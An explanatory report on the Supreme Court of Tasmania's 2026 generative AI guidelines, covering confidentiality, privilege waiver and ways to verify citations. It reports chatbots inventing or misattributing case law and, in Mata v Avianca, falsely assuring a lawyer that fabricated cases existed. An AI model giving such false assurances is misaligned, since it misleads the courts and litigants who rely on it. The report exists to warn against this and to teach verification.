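# The Supreme Court of Tasmania's 2026 guidelines on generative AI

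## What the court issued and whom it covers

The Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence set out how the Supreme Court of Tasmania, the Australian state's highest court, expects people to use AI when they prepare documents for its proceedings. Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. The court published the guidelines on 21 October 2026, and they took effect that day until further notice. The court intends to review its approach regularly because the technology is changing quickly.

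The court issued the guidelines with Circular to Practitioners No. 14 of 2026, one of the numbered notices it uses to inform lawyers of its arrangements. This account of the guidelines' terms relies on *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), a summary in the trade publication Australasian Lawyer. The summary links to a file with "Draft" in its name, which is probably a leftover, because the Law Society of Tasmania, the lawyers' professional body, lists the circular as issued on 21 October and reproduces its opening, in which the judges "have agreed to publish" the guidelines.

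Tasmania issued its guidelines after the five other states, whose courts had all issued guidance on AI by June 2026, according to the list in UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026). In August, Neilson (2026), in *Blame the chatbot*, described misuse of generative AI as a regular feature of Australian courtrooms. On 16 September, O'Connor (2026), a Greens member of Tasmania's upper house, called for rules on AI after the Parole Board had relied on invented case law, in a media release titled *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied*. Augustine (2026) reported the incident the same day in *'Please explain' after AI fabricated case law used in Neill-Fraser gag order*. The guidelines followed five weeks later. Carolino does not connect them with the Parole Board, and mentions no consultation with the profession before the judges published them.

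### The court and its paperwork

Most Australian states have three levels of court, but the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *About The Court* explains that Tasmania has two, the Magistrates Courts and, above them, the Supreme Court. The Magistrates Courts deal with smaller civil claims, lesser offences and the preliminary stages of serious criminal cases.

The Supreme Court tries people accused of serious crimes, before a judge and usually a jury of twelve. It also hears larger civil disputes, mostly before a judge alone. The Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Jurisdiction* puts the usual threshold for those at $50,000, though the Hobart Community Legal Service describes that limit as "soon $100,000". Much of the court's other work is hearing appeals from magistrates, most tribunals and its own single judges. Appeals from its single judges go to a bench of three or more, whose decisions can be appealed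 only to the High Court of Australia.

All of this depends on documents. Parties file pleadings, which state what they claim or deny; witnesses swear affidavits; and lawyers give the court written submissions that cite earlier decisions, known as authorities. A lawyer who cites an authority tells the judge what the law is. If the decision does not exist, the judge receives a false account of the law, and the other side has to spend time and money searching for the case. Such an error matters even more in an appeal, because lower courts look to the result for guidance in later cases.

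### Why a chatbot can invent a case

Queensland Courts' *The use of generative AI guidelines for judicial officers* defines AI as computer systems able to perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, and generative AI as the form of AI that lets users generate new content. The Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2024) adds that the new content comes from patterns in the material on which a developer trained the system. This largely explains why generative AI can invent legal authorities.

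A chatbot runs on a language model. A developer trains the model by feeding it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting it until it becomes good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. Unless the developer has connected the model to a database, it doesn't look anything up, and it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

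A language model that has processed many thousands of Australian legal citations can reproduce their rigid form perfectly: the names of two parties, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. If a user asks for a leading High Court decision on negligence, the real name and number appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. But there may be only one Tasmanian decision, or none, on a landlord's duty to repair a private jetty, so a model asked for one has very little to reproduce. It still follows the form of a citation, filling it with plausible names, a plausible year and a plausible number. If the user asks for more, it can supply a judge, a set of facts and a passage of reasoning in decent judicial prose.

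Generative AI is probably less reliable on the law of a small state than on that of a large one. A small state's courts decide fewer cases, so the model has less text to learn from and more gaps to fill.

Many current tools search the web or a legal database before they answer, which makes outright invention rarer. But the model still composes the answer from the search results, and it can cite a real case for a proposition that the judges never accepted, or put quotation marks around words that nobody wrote. Readers cannot detect these errors from the style, because the model writes just as fluently whether or not the case exists.

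### Who is covered, and the six expectations

The guidelines apply to lawyers, litigants, witnesses, third parties and any other court users who produce documents for the court's proceedings, whatever their job. They cover a barrister drafting submissions, a man defending a debt claim without a lawyer, an engineer writing an expert report, and a company officer who has no stake in the case but has to prepare a statement for it. The Supreme Court of Western Australia's *Guidelines for the use of generative AI* are similarly broad, and are meant for lawyers, non-lawyers, people representing themselves and expert witnesses.

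The guidelines apply to all of the court's proceedings, including criminal trials, contract disputes and appeals. They cover only the Supreme Court's own proceedings, whereas South Australia's guidelines apply in six courts, from the Supreme Court down to the Magistrates Court and the Youth Court. Tasmania's list of people covered does not include judges. Some other courts, such as Victoria's Supreme Court, deal with judges' own use of AI in a separate document.

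Carolino lists six things that the court expects of its users:

1. They should familiarise themselves with the guidelines.
2. They should understand, at a basic level, what generative AI can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.
3. They should use it appropriately, responsibly and with due care, in line with the duties and obligations they already have.
4. They should verify all the content of a document prepared with generative AI before they submit it.
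5. They should disclose that they used generative AI if asked.
6. They should be ready to explain which tools they used, how they used them and what they did to check the result.

The list does not prohibit AI or require people to disclose its use unless asked, though expert witnesses have their own obligations. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) makes a similar permission explicit in its practice note, which allows court users to prepare documents with AI if they comply with the note.

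Some of the expectations demand much more than others. A "basic level" of understanding is a low bar, and someone who knows that a chatbot composes likely text, which may be false, probably has most of it. Verification is far more demanding because the word "all" covers the dates, sums, names and summaries of evidence in a document, not just the case citations, whose errors make the news. Under the sixth expectation, a judge may ask about a document months after it was written, and an author who kept no note of the tool or the checks will struggle to answer.

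Even the first expectation may be hard to meet, because the Tasmanian guidelines went out with a circular addressed to practitioners but apply equally to people who have never heard of such circulars. Queensland Courts has tried to address this problem with a separate guide, *Artificial intelligence guidelines for non lawyers*, which warns readers not to treat a chatbot as their main source of legal information and points them to free legal databases.

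### A circular and not a practice direction

The Supreme Court of Tasmania issues two numbered series of documents to people who appear before it, and it put the AI guidelines in the less formal series.

Practice directions are formal instructions on how to conduct proceedings. The Supreme Court of Tasmania lists directions on appeal books, written submissions, the citation of judgments, expert evidence, technology in civil litigation and many other subjects. The court's *Court Attire* (2019) is a typical direction that requires lawyers to wear robes and wigs in criminal matters but lets a judge direct otherwise in a particular case. Recent practice directions carry the Chief Justice's authority. *Criminal Case Management List* (2025) appeared "by direction of the Chief Justice", Christopher Shanahan, as did a direction on criminal trials without a jury dated 15 October 2026. The court was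 therefore using this more formal series six days before it published the AI guidelines in its other series.

Circulars are mostly administrative. In 2026 the Supreme Court of Tasmania used them for the next year's sittings calendar, court fees, interest rates, the church service that opens the legal year and a national test of the AusAlert warning system. Some only report a change made elsewhere. In the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *Supreme Court Rules 2000* (2026), for example, the registrar told lawyers about a new scale of costs, but the scale took effect through amended court rules and would have applied without the circular.

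Circulars from the Supreme Court of Tasmania can contain mandatory requirements. Under the circular *Conduct of Criminal Case Management Lists* (2025), for example, lawyers "must" send all communications about the cases in one list to a single email address. The word "guidelines" doesn't reliably show that a document is optional either, since the court used it in the title of a 2005 practice direction on the disclosure of insolvency practitioners' fees. Circulars and practice directions can also cover the same subject. On 7 July 2025, the court issued a practice direction on the criminal case management list and a circular with the dates for it.

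According to Circular No. 14, the judges agreed among themselves to publish the guidelines. The same judges will read the documents, so a lawyer would be unwise to take the guidelines less seriously than a direction on court dress.

The judges have not publicly explained why they preferred a circular. One plausible reason is that they have promised a review, and a court that expects to revise a text often may not want to present it as settled procedure. That cannot be the decisive reason, because the court also replaces its practice directions fairly often.

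### What guidelines can add to existing duties

Other courts have chosen a firmer legal basis for their guidance. The Federal Court of Australia consulted inside and outside the court, then issued a practice note. Its *Notice to the Profession* (2026) ties the practice note to existing legal and professional obligations. The Supreme Court of South Australia began with a survey and a call for submissions in May 2025. Its judges then approved guidelines, adopted from 1 January 2026, which were shortly to have force under rules of court, according to the court's *Supreme Court issues guidelines for the use of generative AI* (2026). Carolino reports no such step in Tasmania.

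For lawyers the difference is smaller than it looks, because their serious obligations predate the guidelines. The Law Society of NSW's *A Solicitor's Guide to Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how general conduct rules apply to AI use in that state, including those on competence, honesty, confidentiality and the duty to the court. *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reproduces a passage in which a judge dealing with a solicitor's misuse of AI relied on similar duties: the paramount duty to the court, which includes not misleading it knowingly or recklessly; the duty to work competently and diligently; and the duty not to damage public confidence in the administration of justice. A Hobart lawyer who filed an invented authority on 20 October 2026, the day before the guidelines appeared, would have had no good answer to a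 complaint based on those duties.

Guidelines cannot amend a statute or rewrite the profession's conduct rules, and the third expectation leaves existing duties unchanged. But they can make a general duty specific. The duty of competence does not by itself establish whether a lawyer must check every line of an AI draft, or whether a judge may ask which chatbot produced it. The guidelines answer both questions. They also make ignorance a poor excuse, and they give judges a published standard to apply when there is a problem with a document and the court has to decide on a response, such as an order for costs. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, a chapter of that state's inquiry into AI in courts, treats restating existing duties as a proper function of such documents.

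The guidelines add more for people who are not lawyers. A self-represented litigant or a witness owes the court honesty but has sworn no professional oath, answers to no regulator and has probably never read a rule about competence. An instruction to act "in line with existing duties" gives such a person little guidance. The instructions to verify everything and be ready to explain the checks give them much more, and may be the only written standard of care many of them ever see.

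## Choosing an AI tool and protecting confidential information

Court users have to decide what to type into a chatbot before they can check its output, and a mistake in what they type is usually permanent. A lawyer can delete an invented authority from a draft, but can't retrieve a client's psychiatric report after pasting it into a free chatbot, because the report has already been sent to a company's servers.

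The guidelines list confidential, suppressed or private information among the areas where generative AI poses a greater risk to the administration of justice. Carolino reports no outright ban on entering such information and no list of approved tools, so court users must decide what to enter and which tool to use.

### Whether to use AI for the task

In December 2024 the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner, the Law Society of NSW and the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia issued a joint statement on AI in legal practice. They suggest that lawyers use AI only for low-risk tasks that are easy to verify, such as drafting a polite email or structuring an argument, and that firms prohibit it for riskier work, such as translating advice into another language or analysing an unfamiliar legal concept. The Law Society of NSW has also published a flowchart in which AI is potentially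 suitable for drafting, summarising, extracting, rewriting or researching, provided the work would be repetitive or formulaic if done by hand.

Neither test settles whether to use AI to summarise a long bundle of documents, probably one of the jobs lawyers most want to hand over. The work is formulaic enough, but it isn't easy to verify, because the solicitor has to go back to the documents to find out what the summary left out.

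### What the law protects

Client confidences are the broadest category of confidential information, because a solicitor must keep confidential almost everything learned while acting for a client. Tasmania's Legal Profession (Solicitors' Conduct) Rules 2020 follow a national model, under which solicitors may not disclose this information outside the firm and the people it engages unless the client authorises it or another exception applies. The model also includes a duty of competence. A solicitor arguably breaches that duty by using a chatbot without knowing where it sends the text they enter, even if no confidential information leaks.

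Legal professional privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, but stronger. It covers confidential communications made for the dominant purpose of legal advice or litigation, and it lets the client refuse to produce them, even to a court. The privilege belongs to the client, so the lawyer must not give it up without the client's authority. A breach of confidence may lead to a complaint, but a loss of privilege, known as waiver, can give the opponent access to the client's legal advice.

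Suppression orders prohibit people from publishing a name or a piece of evidence. They can bind people outside the case as well as the parties, and a breach can be contempt of court. Some prohibitions apply without an order. For example, section 194K of Tasmania's Evidence Act 2001 restricts the publication of details that identify complainants in sexual cases. Typing a suppressed name into a chatbot may or may not count as publishing it, so it is safer to leave the name out.

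Personal information often concerns people who never chose to be in the litigation, such as a witness, a child or a co-worker named in an incident report. The federal Privacy Act 1988 limits how the organisations it covers may use and disclose this information, and Tasmania's Personal Information Protection Act 2004 does the same for the state's public bodies. Murray, Nolan and Pajaczkowska-Russell (2026) point out in *Contentious AI* that a tool that processes data in another country can trigger the Privacy Act's rules on overseas disclosure.

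The last category is material that a court's procedures compelled someone to hand over, for instance under a subpoena (an order to produce documents or give evidence). The recipient may use it only for that litigation, unless the court permits otherwise or receives the material into evidence. Lawyers call this duty the implied undertaking, or the Harman undertaking after an English case, although nobody has to promise anything. It also binds litigants who don't have lawyers.

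The Law Society of NSW concludes that lawyers must not disclose such material when they use generative AI. That is right for public tools but probably too broad for closed ones. The undertaking limits what people may use a document for, and a solicitor who summarises subpoenaed records for the case is using them for the case. A problem arises if the provider may also use the records to improve its product.

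### How public and closed tools differ

A public tool is open to anyone and may keep or reuse what people type in, while a closed tool runs in a controlled setting that limits who can see the data. Both normally send the text from the user's device to a computer that runs the model, often one that the provider owns or rents. The important differences are how long the provider may store the text, whether it may train future models on it, and who may read it.

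Queensland Courts advise judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to all the world. This is a sound working rule, though it overstates what usually happens. A chatbot's model does not normally learn from a conversation during the conversation itself. The provider would have to include the conversation in later training, and even then the model would seldom reproduce a passage it had processed only once. A conversation is more likely to leak because an employee reviews it, a hacker steals it, or the police obtain the records.

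Closed tools reduce these risks mainly through their contracts. Murray and colleagues recommend terms that forbid the provider from training on the customer's data or letting its staff read it, restrict access, require deletion on request, and specify where the data is stored and who owns the output. Without such terms, even an expensive business product can expose documents to strangers, because some providers have people review inputs for safety or quality.

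Paying for an AI tool doesn't make it closed, because a personal subscription may run on much the same terms as the free version. Business News' *Managing legal privilege risks in the age of generative AI* raises the question of "how 'closed' is closed?" and advises lawyers to check the terms for any rights the provider keeps. It also reports that 72 per cent of lawyers in a 2025 Western Australian survey saw the disclosure of confidential or privileged information as a main barrier to adopting AI.

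Good contract terms still leave some risk, because a provider can break them or suffer a data breach. Lawyers less often discuss the risk inside the firm. If a closed tool can search all of the firm's files, a solicitor's question about one client may bring up another client's confidential information. The Law Society of NSW recommends giving a tool only the data it needs and limiting which staff can use it.

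Lawyers and judges sometimes call ChatGPT "open source" when they mean that the public can use it. An open model is one that anyone can download. A firm can run it on its own computer without sending any data elsewhere, so it may be the most private option.

### Whether using an AI tool waives privilege

No Australian court has directly decided whether a person waives privilege by entering material into an AI tool. Murray and colleagues knew of no such case in May 2026, and *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask* (Adhikari, 2026) still treated the question as untested on 20 October.

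The nearest thing is a warning from the appeal judges of the Federal Circuit and Family Court in *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)* (Aldridge, Campton and Christie, 2025), a husband's appeal against parenting orders. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer (2026) reproduces, the judges said that a person who puts court documents into an open AI program might breach the ban on communicating accounts of family proceedings to the public. They added that entering documents into a program which "stores, collates and replicates data" may waive privilege, and urged "extreme caution".

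The passage is a warning, not a ruling, because the judges wrote "may" and the husband's appeal did not depend on privilege. They were worried about the program's storage and reuse of data, not its use of AI as such.

That fits the general Australian test from the High Court's decision in *Mann v Carnell* (1999). A client waives privilege by acting inconsistently with the confidentiality that the privilege protects, and, as Mondaq notes, the client's own intention is not decisive. Sharing a document with an outsider does not always waive privilege. In *Mann*, the head of the Australian Capital Territory's government had shared privileged legal advice with a member of the legislature in confidence, and the High Court found no waiver. An AI provider under a strict duty of confidence is in a position rather like that legislator's, unlike a provider that may train on the document and pass it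 to others.

Foreign decisions differ. In *Munir*, a British immigration tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. According to Clayton Utz's *AI and legal professional privilege*, the tribunal distinguished business tools with contractual and technical safeguards. In *United States v Heppner*, a criminal defendant who already had lawyers used the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work on his defence strategy and later gave his lawyers the results. The FBI seized the records. Judge Rakoff held that the records were never privileged because Claude was not a lawyer, the defendant had not been seeking advice from his lawyers, and the provider's terms left no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

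A week before the written reasons in *Heppner*, a Michigan court was more lenient in *Warner v Gilbarco*. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her employment discrimination case, and her opponents demanded everything about that use. The court refused the demand and remarked in passing that sharing material with an AI tool does not waive protection.

*Heppner* may be a poor guide to how a Tasmanian court would treat someone in that woman's position. Section 120 of the state's Evidence Act protects confidential documents that a party without a lawyer prepares for the dominant purpose of the proceeding, so not having a lawyer would not defeat the claim. But the document must still be confidential, so the chatbot's terms matter here too.

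An Australian court would probably find that someone had waived privilege by uploading a lawyer's advice to a free chatbot whose terms allowed training and disclosure, but probably not where a firm used a closed tool under strict terms. The outcome is less certain for a consumer account with training switched off, because the provider still keeps the conversation for a time and may let staff read it. A careful lawyer will avoid using such an account for privileged material.

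### What regulators tell lawyers to do

The joint statement of December 2024 states that lawyers cannot safely enter confidential, sensitive or privileged client information into any public tool, and that they must review the contract carefully before using a commercial tool with client information. The ACT Law Society (2025) based its own guidance on the statement. The Legal Profession Board of Tasmania is not one of the three bodies that wrote the statement, and the uniform legislation it relies on does not cover Tasmania. But Tasmania's conduct rules come from the same national model, so a Tasmanian solicitor who ignored the statement would be taking a needless risk.

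The guidance is less consistent on whether the client has to agree. The joint statement does not require the client's consent to use a commercial tool, but the Law Institute of Victoria's 2025 ethics guidelines, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission summarises, advise lawyers never to enter confidential or privileged information into open-source or commercial systems without it. The Law Society of NSW also advises solicitors to make sure that the client knows and approves. The Law Council of Australia went further and recommended that the Federal Court consider a general prohibition on uploading confidential information about proceedings. Hamilton Locke's *How AI tools are quietly undermining legal professional privilege* quotes this recommendation from the Council's 2025 submission to the court.

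It is better practice to get the client's consent before entering their confidential information into an AI tool, because the confidentiality and privilege at risk belong to the client. Adding a paragraph on this to the solicitor's engagement agreement takes almost no effort.

### A 200-page bundle

Suppose a Hobart solicitor acts for a warehouse worker who is suing over a back injury. The solicitor wants a summary of a 200-page bundle that contains a specialist's medical report on the client, a barrister's email advising on the prospects of success, and records that a former employer produced under subpoena. Her firm has a closed AI tool, and she has a free chatbot on her phone.

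None of the bundle should go into the free chatbot. Deleting the client's name wouldn't make the medical report safe to enter, because in a state of fewer than 600,000 people an age, an occupation and an unusual injury may be enough to identify someone. It wouldn't make the email safe either, because the advice itself is confidential. The solicitor can safely ask a public tool a general question that contains no facts from the file, such as what a particular spinal operation involves.

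Before she opens the closed tool she should split the bundle, because a single upload would apply one decision to three kinds of material.

The lawyer can enter the medical report into the tool if the client agrees, the contract rules out training and human review, and the data is stored somewhere the firm's privacy obligations allow. She should first check how the firm got the report. If the specialist wrote it for the litigation and nobody has yet served it on the other side, it may also be privileged. If the firm obtained it under compulsion, the implied undertaking applies.

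The barrister's email could lawfully go into the same tool on the same conditions, but she should leave it out. It is perhaps three pages long, so she can read it faster than she can check a summary, and the courts have not yet settled the law on waiver. Also, if she later sends a combined summary to an expert witness, forgetting that paragraph nine came from the advice, she may waive privilege even if using the tool did not.

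The client's consent does not allow the solicitor to upload the subpoenaed records, because the client cannot release her from an obligation to the court. She should read the terms on which the court gave access, and any suppression order, before uploading anything. If those permit it, she can put the records in a workspace that the firm uses only for this case, under a contract that bars the provider from using them for anything else. The New South Wales courts impose similar conditions, which are a sensible minimum in Tasmania. The firm must also keep the records out of any general library that the tool searches for other clients, because the undertaking continues after the case ends. If the solicitor cannot confirm all this, she or a colleague must summarise the records by hand.

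She should note which tool she used, with what settings and for which documents, because the court may later want an explanation. Adhikari expects that firms that can produce these records will be in the best position when a court first tests privilege over AI-assisted work. But the note should be brief and factual, because Murray and colleagues warn that prompts themselves may not be privileged.

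If the worker had no solicitor, he would probably have only the free chatbot. He could choose to give it his own medical history, which would reduce his privacy and might harm his case, but he would have to read his former employer's records himself.

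## Checking a document before filing it

The guidelines name pleadings, written submissions and lists of documents as riskier uses of generative AI, as Carolino reports, and they require court users to verify all the content of these documents before submitting them. The checking differs by document. Written submissions contain legal argument, so most of the checking goes into the cases and statutes they cite. A pleading may cite no cases, but every name, date, sum, contract term and admission in it has to match the client's file. A party who admits something by mistake may need the court's permission to take it back. A list of documents shows the other side which relevant documents a party has, so its author must check that each one exists and fits its description, and that none is missing.

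Carolino reports no prescribed method for any of this. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (2026) gives a fair summary of the aim when it tells its own users to verify and proofread AI-generated content and to make sure that references to legislation and cases exist and are accurate. In practice, this takes a series of small checks, each catching a different error.

### The authorities, step by step

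The check starts with finding the decision in an official or established source and opening it, which catches wholly invented cases. For Tasmanian cases, the sources are the court's own published judgments, a subscription service, or AustLII, a free database of Australian law run by two Sydney universities. If the decision is in none of them, the author should remove it from the draft unless they can get a copy from the court.

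A web search is a poor substitute, because a result may repeat the invented citation. A hit in a legal database also proves little until the author opens it, because judges now quote invented citations to condemn them, so a fake case name can appear in a real judgment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these fake authorities. Reports and articles need the same care. The Law Society of NSW describes *Murray v Victoria*, a native title case in which a junior solicitor working remotely had no access to the source materials and relied on Google Scholar for her footnotes. Most of the reports and papers she cited did not exist or had the wrong details.

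Judges use much the same search to identify invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, quotes a United States federal court that searched for a decision called *Hogan v Allstate*. The database number in the citation led to no case, the court's filing system had no case between those parties, the docket number had the wrong format, and no judge in the district had the initials attached to the docket number.

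Next, the author compares the name, citation, court and date in the draft with those on the decision. This catches a citation that mixes details from two real cases, which a hurried search can miss because it still finds a real case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into types and illustrates this one with a lawyer in Pennsylvania who cited a 2019 state decision called *Tinch* but gave the database number of *Dolberry v Jakob*, a federal case from New York. In Tasmania, the court's abbreviation needs particular attention because TASFC denotes the Full Court, which hears appeals, while TASSC usually denotes a single judge. Swapping them makes a decision look more or less authoritative than it is.

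The author then reads the cited paragraph and the text around it. The least serious error this can reveal is a wrong paragraph number. A more serious one is attributing to the court a view it did not adopt. Judges spend many paragraphs summarising arguments they then reject, and an appeal judgment may include a dissent, so a sentence can appear word for word in a real judgment without being the law.

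The hardest thing to check is whether the passage supports the proposition, and no lookup tool can settle that. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists what the answer depends on, including the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. A New South Wales decision about a New South Wales statute may be genuine but no help in interpreting a Tasmanian Act with different wording. Such errors come to light when an opponent or a judge reads the case. Liu and colleagues describe a defence lawyer who cited *Blackwell v Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about a defamatory statement, although the decision doesn't discuss this. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) covered a hearing at which at least six of the cases in a lawyer's motion turned out not to support the points he had cited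 them for.

Quotations need a separate word-for-word check against the source, because a document can summarise a case correctly and still misquote it. *Chambers v NASCO* is a real decision of the United States Supreme Court, but Liu and colleagues report that one litigant quoted a line from it about courts' power "to police themselves" that does not appear in the decision. Searching the judgment for a distinctive phrase is quick, but the author should still compare the whole passage by eye, since changing "may" to "must" can misstate the law even if every other word is correct.

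The last step is to check whether each authority is still good law. An appeal court may have reversed the decision, a later case may have overruled its reasoning, or parliament may have changed the statute. The author can find reversals and overrulings with a citator, which is an index of later cases that mention a decision. AustLII has a free one, and the subscription services add notes on how later judges treated the case. To find changes to the statute, the author has to compare the version in force when the case was decided with the version that governs the present dispute.

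Even when every case in an AI draft is genuine, some may no longer be good law. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. In a contested hearing, the other side's lawyers will usually catch an overruled case, because they can check its status in two minutes.

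Opponents and judges do not catch every error. Charlotin's database includes *H. C. v Contreras*, a California appeal from May 2026, and lists both a lawyer and a judge as the users of AI. The entry records one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule, and the appeal court reversed the judgment.

### Facts, dates and lists of documents

A chatbot can also misstate the facts that its user gave it. It may turn a date of diagnosis into a date of injury, merge two people with the same surname, or add a detail that no witness mentioned. The other side can often expose such an error without legal research, since it may hold the same letter, invoice or medical record. Otherwise, the error may not emerge until cross-examination, where it damages the credibility of a witness who didn't write it.

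The remedy is to write the source beside every factual statement in the draft, such as a page of the file, a paragraph of an affidavit or a line of a bank statement, and to remove any statement that has none. Dates need an extra check because limitation periods run from them. If a pleading misdates an accident by a month, the defendant may be able to argue that the claim is too late.

Lists of documents need checking in both directions. Checking each entry against the file exposes documents that do not exist or have the wrong date or description. Omissions show up only when someone checks each document in the file against the list, and the AI tool may well have skipped an email that hurts its user's case. This second check matters most to the opponent, who has no other way of knowing what is missing. It should also pick up privileged documents that the tool has put in the wrong part of the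 list.

*FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim* (Carolino, July 2026) reported the case of a man who had put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert". The judge said his reliance on a misleading evidence list came close to contempt of court.

Somebody who knows the case has to read the whole document and decide whether it says what the client wants to say, because some defects are neither legal nor factual errors. Harvey's research, as Hicks reports it, also found that models conceded points the client did not need to give up and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A citation check would not catch either problem. *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called 'AI slop'* (Carolino, 2026) reports on an insurance pleading that the judge described as highly repetitive, confusing and difficult to follow, problems that a citation check would not have fixed either.

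### Why a chatbot cannot confirm its own answer

The Law Society of NSW tells solicitors not to use generative AI to verify sources that AI produced. In *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer swore that he had asked ChatGPT whether its citations were real. ChatGPT answered that the cases existed and that he could find them on legal research databases, according to the Law Society, but several were fictitious.

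Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation adds almost nothing, because the second answer comes from the same model as the first. A model that made up a plausible citation will produce an equally plausible reply when asked about it, and that reply is often yes. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models on finding, completing and checking American case citations without a database. On the tasks that depended most on retrieving an authority, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers, such as a specific but wrong case, more than 94 per cent of the time. A chatbot that can search the web may include a useful link to the judgment, but the user still has to open the link and read the judgment.

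AI tools built for checking do better. Liu and colleagues gave five models 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. The best, GPT-5 with access to search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. It caught 95 per cent of altered quotations, 83 per cent of misrepresented cases and only 53 per cent of wrong page references. Judging by the researchers' combined score for GPT-5, roughly six in ten of its warnings were about correct citations.

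A different model gives a better second opinion than the same one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a chatbot's choice of authority only when a second, specialised model agreed with it. That is well short of verification, so the person who signs the document still has to have opened the cases. An AI checker is useful as an extra pass because tired human readers also miss things. The GPT-5 checker even found several errors in briefs that lawyers had written before chatbots were in use.

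### How often AI tools get citations wrong

Liu and colleagues also provide the most useful measurement of invented cases. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. The requests resembled filings in which courts had already found invented authorities. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free American database. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

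About 25 per cent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. The rise is a good reason not to assume that a newer model needs less checking, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so even the last figure is becoming outdated. Newer models also put more citations in each document, many of them to less familiar cases.

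These rates leave out real cases that do not support the point they are cited for, which seem to be the larger problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations that 15 models made to numbered legal provisions. Only 1.6 per cent of the provisions did not exist, but another 45.2 per cent were real provisions that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3 per cent of the time and the worst 23.1 per cent. An AI system did the marking, though it agreed with a three-person legal team on 91 per cent of the answers they both assessed. Colombian law relies on codes more than on cases, so the proportions may not carry over to Tasmania. The general pattern probably does, because naming a real provision is much easier for a model than picking the right one.

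Demir's experiment suggests how this happens. Demir gave each model passages from American judgments and asked it to choose, from a list, what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the correct answer and left "none of these" as an option. The six general-purpose models still chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case supporting a proposition that no court has ever accepted is likewise asking a question for which every case it could name is wrong.

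Output from specialised legal research tools still needs checking. Demir notes that in October 2026 a United States federal court was dealing with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent for tools that search a legal database before answering, but those figures describe an earlier generation of products.

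All the recent studies tested American or Colombian law, and the rates they found may well be too low for the law of a state as small as Tasmania.

### How many cases have reached the courts

Charlotin's database is the usual source for counts. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore omits invented authorities that nobody noticed, and those that an opponent noticed but the court did not mention.

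The database of hallucinations in legal filings held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. When Demir consulted the database in the autumn, it held 2,203 cases, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

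Sources disagree on whether the problem is still growing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a United States appeals court, wrote that it "shows no sign of abating". But Robert's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

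The fall may be partly due to recent cases that haven't been found yet. Robert's figures imply that about 1,840 of the cases date from before July, but the database held only 1,598 on 9 June, and three more weeks at the second quarter's pace would have added about 100. Charlotin probably found the other 140 or so later, which means the counts for the most recent quarters will grow too. A real decline is still possible, particularly in crude inventions, which are the easiest errors for better software to prevent.

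Australia accounts for a small part of the total. The Law Gazette (2026) attributed 1,115 of the June cases to the United States and 59 to the United Kingdom, leaving 424 for all other countries, including Canada and Australia. CFLP's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025), from a research centre at UNSW, describes Australian cases individually. The 2025 cases alone come from a range of courts and tribunals, including the New South Wales Court of Appeal, the County Court of Victoria, the Supreme Court of Queensland and the Fair Work Commission.

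### Twenty citations

Suppose a chatbot drafts a submission with 20 citations, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 per cent, so there is about a 33 per cent chance of at least one error.

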